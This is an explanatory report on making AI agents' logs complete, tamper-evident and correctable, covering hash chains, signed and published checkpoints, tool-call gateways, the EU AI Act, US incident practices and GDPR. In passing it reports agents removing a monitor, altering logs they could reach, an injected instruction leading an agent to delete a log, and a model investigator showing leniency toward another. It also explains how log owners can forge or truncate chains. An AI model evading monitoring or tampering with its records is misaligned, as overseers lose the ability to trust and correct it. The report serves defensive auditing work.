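Each dimension has its own measures. Measures of lifecycle coverage include the share of phases that the log contains and the amount of activity in the missing phases. Both are needed because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. The main measure of attribution is the share of actions that an auditor can trace from the program that carried them out to the person who started the task.

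Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, the auditor cannot decide whether the system complied.

To check the rule that a supervisor must approve the exact draft the agent sends, the auditor needs to know which draft the supervisor approved, which draft the agent sent, and when each event happened. If the software records "approved" but not which draft, the rule is undecidable for every email. If four of the shop's ten rules need this missing field, only 60% of the rules are decidable.

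The result, which the researchers do not claim is deep, follows from their assumption that a decision requires every field. Many real rules are less strict. For example, if a rule requires an email to have a supervisor's approval and be sent before 18:00, an email sent at 21:00 violates it whoever approved it. A missing approval field prevents the auditor from confirming compliance with such a rule, but not always from finding a violation. The result also covers only rules that a program can check, and whether an email would allow a stranger to identify the customer is usually a matter of judgement.

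People should write down the rules before deciding what to log. The shop could then add the draft's number to each approval with almost no effort, whereas nobody can add it reliably a year later.

### Evidence from before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues tested one method of improving an audit at each possible stage: before an agent runs, while it runs, and afterwards.

To check systems before they run, the researchers used a program that searches source code for security faults. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects. Of these, it rated 269 (44%) as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs.

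These findings are only indirect evidence about logs, because a program can have a serious security fault and an excellent log, or the reverse. The scanner also raises false alarms. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, a newer version reported 680 findings and then automatically classified 615 of them as probably false. Most of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its add-ons, so the share of false alarms may be lower for other programs. But only 134 of the earlier version's 617 findings were in the highest confidence category, so 617 is not a count of confirmed faults.

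During a run, the researchers used Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. Aegis checks the call for signs of danger and against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed log entry with the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A user would not notice this, since a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

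Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected the attacks themselves. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If false alarms occur independently, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls has about a 70% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). An operator annoyed by these interruptions may loosen the rules, though Aegis could still record every call without blocking any.

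The third method identifies who wrote what when the logs are missing. Several agents may write parts of a report that someone then copies into an email, which removes any record of authorship. Nian and colleagues had each agent's software slightly shift its word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys moves a window along the text, calculates which agent's pattern best fits the words inside it, and looks for the points where the pattern changes.

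They tested the method on groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. It attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The sections it identified overlapped well with the real ones, and it reconstructed most of their order.

The researchers then damaged the evidence by removing the agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between their contributions, or replacing sensitive details with placeholders. With all names removed, the method's agent-level attribution score was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is the share of correct names, the method did no better than chance. But the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the score measures something stricter.

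The method has to be set up in advance because the software adds the pattern while the agent writes. It can show which agent wrote a sentence, but not whether that agent queried a database or had permission to do so. The researchers have not tested it against someone who tries to remove the pattern.

### Recording changes to the model

Suppose the shop's agent has sent emails for months without trouble and then starts including dates of birth on 3 November. A complete log of its runs shows when the problem began but may not show what changed. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail to explain such changes. It covers the choice of a model, its training data, tests, deployment, changes to its settings, and incidents.

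Their trail also records human decisions. An approval entry names the person responsible, the reason and any conditions, and a waiver entry shows who allowed an exception to the normal rules and for how long. In the shop's case, the trail might show that an employee deployed a new prompt template on 2 November and that a manager had approved it after tests that included no personal data. This would give the auditor a plausible cause, which the shop could test by running the agent with the old template.

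Nian and colleagues point out that this trail follows the history of a model rather than the steps of an agent. It has entry types for the start of training and the end of a deployment, but none for a retry or for one agent handing work to another. It also records approvals, but no program checks them against a rule. The two kinds of record therefore complement each other, and a deployment number in both would let an auditor find which version of the agent sent a particular email.

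Several organisations may each hold part of the history, and the company that trained the model may not want to show its data to the shop. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details and a fingerprint of the relevant file. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the data, that the shop's and the company's records concern the same model. The researchers have built a small open-source library to show that such a trail is feasible, but they have not tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

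### How a hash chain reveals a change

The fingerprint is a hash, a number of fixed length computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the hash function that Ojewale and colleagues use.

A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new calculation. If *eᵢ* is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and || means that two texts are joined end to end, then:

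hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, *h₀*. Suppose a log has three entries:

1. "10:02, agent read the record of customer 2041"
2. "10:04, filter blocked a draft with a date of birth"
3. "10:08, agent sent the email"

The software calculates h₁ from h₀ and the first entry, h₂ from h₁ and the second, and h₃ from h₂ and the third. An administrator later changes the second entry to "10:04, agent saved a draft". The table compares the hashes in the log with those an auditor calculates from the altered text. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

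| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash calculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | c27e | 5b06 |
| 3 | 81d4 | e913 |

The first hash matches and the second does not, so the auditor knows that someone changed the second entry or its hash. If the administrator also replaces c27e with 5b06, the second hash matches, but the third does not, because it was computed from c27e. The administrator then has to replace 81d4 with e913 too.

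The hash function and the starting value are not secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes after it so that everything matches. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the remaining two still have correct hashes, and nothing in the log shows that there was a third. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this is true only if the auditor has a reliable copy of the latest hash from somewhere else.

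### Limiting what the owner of a log can rewrite

One remedy is a digital signature. The program that writes the log signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the secret key can recalculate the hashes but cannot sign them.

Signing a log does not protect it if the key is on the same machine and the administrator can read it. Moving the key to a separate signing service helps only if the service will not sign two different versions of the same entry. Nian and colleagues rank integrity on a scale from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures, but the scale does not account for who holds the key. A signed log whose owner has the key may be less reliable than an unsigned log that someone else keeps.

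Outside custody means storing the log where the people or programs it describes cannot change it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that sends events from the agents' environment to a separate, append-only log, where the agents can neither read nor modify earlier entries. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found in an autumn 2026 preprint that agents could alter logs they could access. Outside custody prevents that, but it does not protect the log from the administrators of the separate environment. In a dispute between a shop and a customer, for example, a log kept in another part of the shop is still under the shop's control.

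The third remedy is to publish a checkpoint. Suppose the shop sends its latest hash to its accountant every evening. If an administrator rewrites Tuesday's log on Thursday, the recalculated hash no longer matches the one the accountant received. The accountant learns nothing about the customers, because the hash does not contain the entries. But like a signature added late, the checkpoint cannot reveal changes the administrator made before the accountant received it.

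### The Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined detailed entries, a hash chain and published checkpoints in one system and measured what each part contributes. The deleted database at Replit was one of the cases that motivated them.

The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
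- the rules that a program checked, with the results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had used and the environment it was in
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The last field includes the hash of the delegating agent's entry, which connects the two logs more reliably than a name would. The recorder also stores the proposed action and the executed command separately, so a reader can compare them.

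The recorder leaves out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's ban on customer logging. But in OpenAI's October incident, the reasoning showed that Astra had recognised the monitoring would disappear, and the eight fields would not have contained this.

#### Grouping the entries

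Publishing a hash for every entry would be expensive, so the recorder groups the entries, for example into batches of 100. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. If *Mₜ* is the root of batch *t*, the recorder calculates:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes *Rₜ* on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Because each *R* includes the previous one, a missing batch breaks the sequence.

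The tree also lets an auditor check one entry without receiving the others. In a batch of 100, the auditor needs the entry, seven hashes from the tree and the previous *R*. Combining them must give the published value. The recorder can encrypt the full content of each event with a separate key, so the shop could reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. But if a court orders the shop to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read everything in it.

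#### Tests with altered logs

The researchers created a log of 10,000 invented events and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two entries. They changed an entry, deleted one, or swapped two. In a fourth attack, they produced a second, internally consistent version of the history, known as a fork. The table shows at how many positions each design revealed the attack.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
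|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle trees revealed these changes because the recorder had stored the original hashes when it closed the batch. An attacker who can also replace those stored hashes could go undetected until the log is compared with a published root. The fork test shows this most clearly, since a complete alternative history passes every internal check.

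None of the designs raised a false alarm. These results confirm that the system works as its designers intended, but they do not measure how often it would catch a real attacker, who would look for weaknesses that the four attacks did not cover.

#### Speed and the price of checkpoints

The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and its entries were 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, but this happened only once per 100 events and could run in the background. The researchers repeated the speed test on 38 events from real coding agents and found a similar pattern.

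At 48 microseconds per entry, someone with full control of a log could also rebuild a chain of one million entries in less than a minute, so the effort of recalculation provides no protection against forgery.

The price of publishing depends on how often the operator publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fee for 100 transactions on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. The table gives their figures for 100,000 events at one event per second. A layer-2 network processes transactions separately and settles them on the main Ethereum blockchain.

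| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on a layer-2 network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite events logged since the last published root. Smaller batches shorten the period open to rewriting but cost more. The period grows if the network is unavailable or the operator delays publication, and this goes unnoticed unless someone is watching.

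Most operators do not need a blockchain. The researchers say that write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. If two companies agree on an auditor in advance, a timestamping service or a public log run by a third party may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is most useful when the parties did not agree on anyone to trust before the dispute. The researchers compared these options in principle but did not test the alternatives to a blockchain.

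#### Searching the entries

The detailed fields made searches much more precise. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the rule check on one destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the right field in the new format returned only that entry. When they looked for whether an agent had delegated the action, the text search returned 13 entries, again with only one relevant.

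This improvement comes from the fields and the search software rather than the cryptography, so an operator could get it without a hash chain. It may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the failures, chose the questions and compared their system with a very basic log.

### What an intact log can still get wrong

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including mistakes. If the agent reports a refund of €400 when the true amount is €40, the chain preserves the €400 entry. The same applies to spoofed tool calls like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. A signature can show which program wrote an entry, but not whether the entry is true.

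Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a related limit. Once an attacker controls the machine, the recorder can still protect the history it had already secured, but it cannot guarantee that any new entry is true.

Events that were never reported leave no trace in the chain either. If the filter never reports the blocked draft at 10:04, the software calculates the hash for the 10:08 entry directly from the hash for the 10:02 entry, and every link is correct. Numbering the entries consecutively does not help, because the software numbers only the entries it receives. A hash chain on Microsoft's audit log would not have revealed the file names missing from Copilot's entries.

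Bindschaedler and colleagues say they did not aim for completeness, so an action that bypasses the recorder is never logged. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. An operator could then no longer switch off the recording unnoticed, but the agent might still find a route around the gateway. A simpler precaution is to give the mail service's password only to the gateway, so that the agent cannot send email any other way. The shop should also compare the gateway's entries with the mail service's log. An email that appears only in the mail service's log is missing from the gateway's record, and hashes cannot detect that kind of gap.

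An intact chain helps protect honest corrections, because a published checkpoint can show that an amendment came after the original entry.

### Objections to detailed logging

Critics of detailed logging can point to its cost, its effect on privacy, the volume of data, and the risk that people will trust the logs too much.

The measured delays are a good answer to the complaint about speed. Storage needs are harder to judge. At 512 bytes each, one million entries take up about half a gigabyte, excluding the full prompts, documents and results, which can be far larger. The operator also has to connect every tool to the recorder and look after the keys. None of the three projects measured how much work this takes in a large company.

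Privacy is a more serious problem, because a log of the email task could contain the customer's date of birth. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes or redacted summaries, restricting access and recording who looks at the log. They also warn against using the log for surveillance of employees or users. Nian and colleagues suggest similar measures but concede that they have not worked out how to keep detailed evidence while following the legal principle of collecting as little data as possible.

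Hashing personal data does not always hide it. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone who knows the rest of an entry can hash it with each date and see which result matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the entry before hashing it and keeping that value secret. Encryption is safer for most content. The operator can later destroy the key and leave the chain intact, although whether this satisfies a customer's right to erasure is a legal question.

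Removing data from a log can also make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed. If the shop deletes every date of birth from its log, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an email contained one. In place of the date, the shop could record the filter's finding ("contains a date of birth: yes"), which is enough to check the rule as long as the filter is reliable.

More log entries do not help if nobody reads them. A single agent can produce dozens of records within seconds, and hundreds of agents may be running at once. The system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* therefore first applies fixed rules that take little computation, and sends only suspicious runs to a language model. A second model improves the rules using harmful runs the rules missed and harmless runs they flagged, while accounting for the resources each audit uses.

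People may never review a run that passes the rules, so the operator should also have them read a random sample of those runs. The volume of entries is still a weaker argument against keeping logs than against relying on them to detect problems immediately, because an auditor investigating a customer's complaint can search for one task number and ignore millions of other entries.

Better technology is less able to prevent false confidence. The Agent Flight Recorder labels a check "verified" when a log entry matches an earlier commitment. A manager might easily take the label to mean that the agent did what the entry describes, which the check does not establish. Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, on which a developer states which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects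 the log, and what happens if entries are missing. The card would make these limits easier to see, but someone would still have to test the developer's answers.

A useful report on the shop's log for Tuesday would include two findings: nobody has changed the entries since the accountant received the hash at 18:00, and 398 of the 400 emails in the mail service's log have a matching entry. Cryptography supports the first finding. The two emails without a matching entry were found only because someone compared the logs.

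## Legal and official rules on keeping and correcting logs

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. It would not require the shop in the email task to send its accountant a hash every evening or to compare its log with the mail service's, though the shop may choose to do both. In October 2026, three US government agencies published more detailed advice on logs, but companies don't have to follow it.

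### What the EU AI Act requires

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, assessing whether someone should get a loan, or identifying people from their faces at a distance. The second covers AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. An agent that emails customers about refunds is in neither group, but the shop's agent would generally be high-risk if it decided which customers could buy on credit.

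Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

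The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. If a bank uses another company's agent to assess loan applications, the bank may have the database log while the provider has the transcript. Each can fulfil its duty without seeing the other's records, so the bank needs a contract that lets it compare both sets of records.

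Six months of logs is enough for some investigations and too little for others. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga gives examples of slow discoveries. An Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had been responsible for a breach. Logs kept for six months would still have existed in both cases. But the gap in Microsoft's Copilot log probably lasted at least a year, so a company that deleted its entries after six months would have lost those from about half of the affected period before the repair. A government memorandum of May 2026 requires US federal agencies to keep their security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services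 turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*.

### What the Act leaves open

None of the three articles requires anyone to test whether a log is complete. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the fields an entry must have. For systems that identify people at a distance, it requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. An auditor can count how many entries have these fields. But the list includes the input only for searches that found a match, so if the system fails to recognise someone, the log may not contain the photograph that would reveal the mistake.

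The articles do not require logs to be protected against alteration either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance, and a provider might protect the log as part of this. However, this protection would not stop the provider's own administrators from rewriting the log.

The Act also has no procedure for correcting a log entry. Article 20 helps indirectly, because it requires a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act to correct the fault and inform the deployers. If a high-risk system's log left out events it should have recorded, as Copilot's did, the provider would probably have to tell deployers when it fixed the fault. They would then know that their old entries were unreliable, but nobody would have to add a note saying so.

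A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It sets out common logging functions and requirements, and a shared log structure. This could make it easier to match entries from different systems, but a log in the right format can still omit events. The draft may change before publication, and ISO and IEC standards are voluntary. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement only after the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

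### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which describes ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

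The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. The October incident in which OpenAI's agent removed a monitor would probably qualify. The document also covers near-misses, which could easily have become control incidents.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend several practices that would produce records the agent does not write. They advise operators to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can keep its own log, and to restrict agents to the intended channels when they communicate with each other. One of their ten practices is to "collect, retain, and analyze evidence", and another is to check and secure the monitors.

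National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by lawyers, advises operators to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. Agents should not be able to reach or interfere with these logs. After an incident, operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the environment it ran in, the network logs and any rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. In the email task, the rejected calls would include the blocked attempt at 10:04. Preserved weights help only if investigators can use them, and in the Hugging Face case they could not use those of the encrypted research model.

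According to the National Law Review, people should verify the key facts of an incident, and models from a different family should cross-check them. This guards against the leniency that GPT-5.6 Sol showed in the Hugging Face investigation. Before restarting an agent, operators should test, for example by replaying the incident, whether their logging works and whether the improved safeguards would have caught it.

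NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the auditors and evaluators should assess the operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection methods. Affected organisations should receive timelines and transcripts. Sharing these would have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their evidence sooner.

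National Law Review suggests that companies have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential. A company could then share a transcript but withhold its own analysis of what went wrong.

The definition of a control incident excludes some failures. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page and an agent obeys it by deleting a log, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed, so not as a control incident, although it may count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Copilot gap does not fit the definition well either, because the fault was in the logging and no agent had broken a rule. A company that followed the advice on reporting control incidents might therefore never report that its log was incomplete.

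The TechRadar article, whose author's company sells security services, objects that the document's list of what to monitor omits identity records. These records show which account or access token an agent used, and the agent does not write them. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, because stolen credentials were among the first evidence connecting the two companies' investigations. The article also notes that the document addresses the companies that run the agents, not the organisations those agents may attack.

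Voluntary advice can still have legal effects. National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The deadline would speed up the first warning, but investigators would still depend on the logs the supplier had kept.

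### The records that investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies records that could confirm each one. The causes fall into three groups: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's errors in understanding the situation or acting on it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls for information about an agent's tools in addition to its activity log. In one of its examples, a customer service agent looks up each customer's past orders. If the order database limits the number of requests, the agent sometimes cannot get the history and gives generic advice instead. A log of its answers would show only poor advice, which a badly trained model could also have given. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to see that the database refused the request.

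A complete log of one run may not explain a failure that began in training. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company later wrote that several changes to the model's training had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need a record of those changes, which logs of user conversations do not contain.

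The table compares the evidence that each set of rules or recommendations covers.

| Evidence | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US practices | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Tool calls, including rejected ones | Activity logs |
| Reasoning | No specific rule | Reasoning traces | Chain of thought |
| Model and set-up | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Weights, saved versions and environments | System documentation and access |
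| Tools and surroundings | No specific rule on logging them | Sandbox and network logs | Information about the tools |
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary | A research proposal |

The most demanding lists of what to keep have no legal force. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and give to investigators on request. A short report could then be shared widely, while sensitive material, such as the chain of thought, would go only to people who need it. Existing incident databases usually lack such material because companies contribute to them voluntarily.

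Another reason to keep the original evidence is that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, since an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a workshop NIST held in May 2026, where participants asked for better ways to preserve evidence and for common formats for incident records.

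Experts from 13 countries who contributed to an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore that month listed auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They treated it as part of design and development, whereas the US practices place evidence collection in incident response. The earlier stage matters more for logs because nobody can preserve an entry that the software never wrote. The experts listed traceable identity as a separate principle, so even a detailed log of actions would fall short if it didn't show which agent had acted.

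### Correcting an entry without hiding it

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule on correcting the electronic records that companies must keep under its regulations, such as drug trial records. Under this rule, part of 21 CFR Part 11, the system must automatically record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep this history for at least as long as the record itself.

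A related FDA rule for laboratory studies, 21 CFR 58.130, also requires a record of the reason for each change and the person responsible. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would not strictly enforce every part of Part 11. Neither rule applies to a shop's refunds, but the principle works for any log that people may later use as evidence.

Suppose the shop's log contains the error from the earlier example, a €40 refund recorded as €400, and an employee called Priya discovers it in November. She leaves the original entry as it is and adds an amendment:

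| Field | Original, entry 118 | Amendment, entry 2207 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 10:09 | 20 November, 15:30 |
| Author | The shop's agent | Priya, accounts department |
| Content | Refund to customer 2041: €400 | The amount in entry 118 is wrong. The refund was €40 |
| Reason | None needed | The agent added a zero |
| Evidence | The agent's self-report | The payment service's record, which matches the bank statement |
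| People to notify | None | The accountant and the customer service team |

The amendment must keep its real date so that a later auditor can see that the agent refused the customer's €25 refund before Priya corrected the figure. If she had backdated the amendment to October, the agent would appear to have ignored the correct figure.

Anyone who looks up entry 118 also needs to see Priya's correction in entry 2207, so the log software can keep a separate index of amendments and show a warning beside the original. The original text does not change, so any hash calculated from it still matches. If Priya's correction is also wrong, a third entry can correct it, and all three stay readable.

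The notices are the easiest part for a company to forget. The accountant needs the correct total for October, and the customer service team has to reconsider the refusal. The shop can find the people to notify by checking who opened or exported the entry, although this will miss anyone who received the figure in a forwarded email. A further entry should record when each person confirmed receiving the correction.

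The shop should also limit who can add amendments. An agent could propose one, but if it can approve its own amendments, it can add a false explanation to an accurate record. Having a second employee check the evidence would also reduce the risk of an honest mistake.

One correction can also cover many entries. If the log failed to record approvals between 3 and 9 October, a single amendment can give the period and the cause. If a supervisor later remembers approving an email on 5 October, the shop can add her statement, dated when she made it, but should not fill in the missing approval as if the software had recorded it at the time.

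### Permanent logs and the rights of the people in them

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. Article 17 gives them the right to have their data deleted in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. An organisation that keeps every log entry forever may be unable to respect these rights.

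The conflict over corrections is the easier one to resolve. "€400" misstates what the customer received but accurately records what the agent wrote. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam. It held that a candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, because the answers are meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. The judgment concerned an exam and an older law, so it does not settle the question for agent logs, but it supports keeping the original with a clear amendment. The agent's memory serves a different purpose, so the shop should replace the wrong figure there. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires the shop to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

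Deletion is harder to reconcile with a permanent log. Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete her date of birth, which appears in the blocked draft from 10:04. The exceptions in Article 17 include data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A bank with a high-risk system can rely on the AI Act's logging duty for at least some of its entries. The shop's email agent is not high-risk, so the shop would need another reason to keep the data, such as a dispute with the customer over the email. That reason may no longer apply once the dispute is over.

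The US practices can increase this tension for companies that also operate in Europe, because reasoning traces and rejected tool calls may contain a lot of personal data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the practices with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

There are several common remedies:

- **Separate storage.** The log contains only a reference number, and the draft is in another database where the shop can delete it. Names and dates can still enter the log through free text, such as an agent's explanation of what it did.
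- **Replacing names with codes.** This hides the customer's identity from most readers. If the shop can connect the code to her, the entry is still personal data and the GDPR continues to apply.
- **Encryption.** If a single key protects a whole day of 400 emails, destroying it to delete one makes the other 399 unreadable too, so each customer needs a separate key. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup.
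- **Automatic deletion.** The shop deletes old entries after a fixed period, which it can extend during an investigation. A fault discovered after the deadline may then be impossible to trace.

In a hash chain, the shop can delete the text of an entry and keep its hash, so that an auditor can still check the entries that follow. But nobody can then tell from the log what the deleted text said. A dishonest administrator could therefore delete an embarrassing entry and claim that a customer had asked for the deletion.

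The shop should therefore record each deletion in a new entry that gives the date, the person responsible, the legal reason and the type of data, but not the data itself. An entry might read "Date of birth removed from entry 104 at the customer's request, approved by the data protection officer". An auditor could compare this with the shop's file of customer requests. If the log shows 12 such deletions and the file contains only 9 requests, the auditor can ask about the three deletions that have no matching request.
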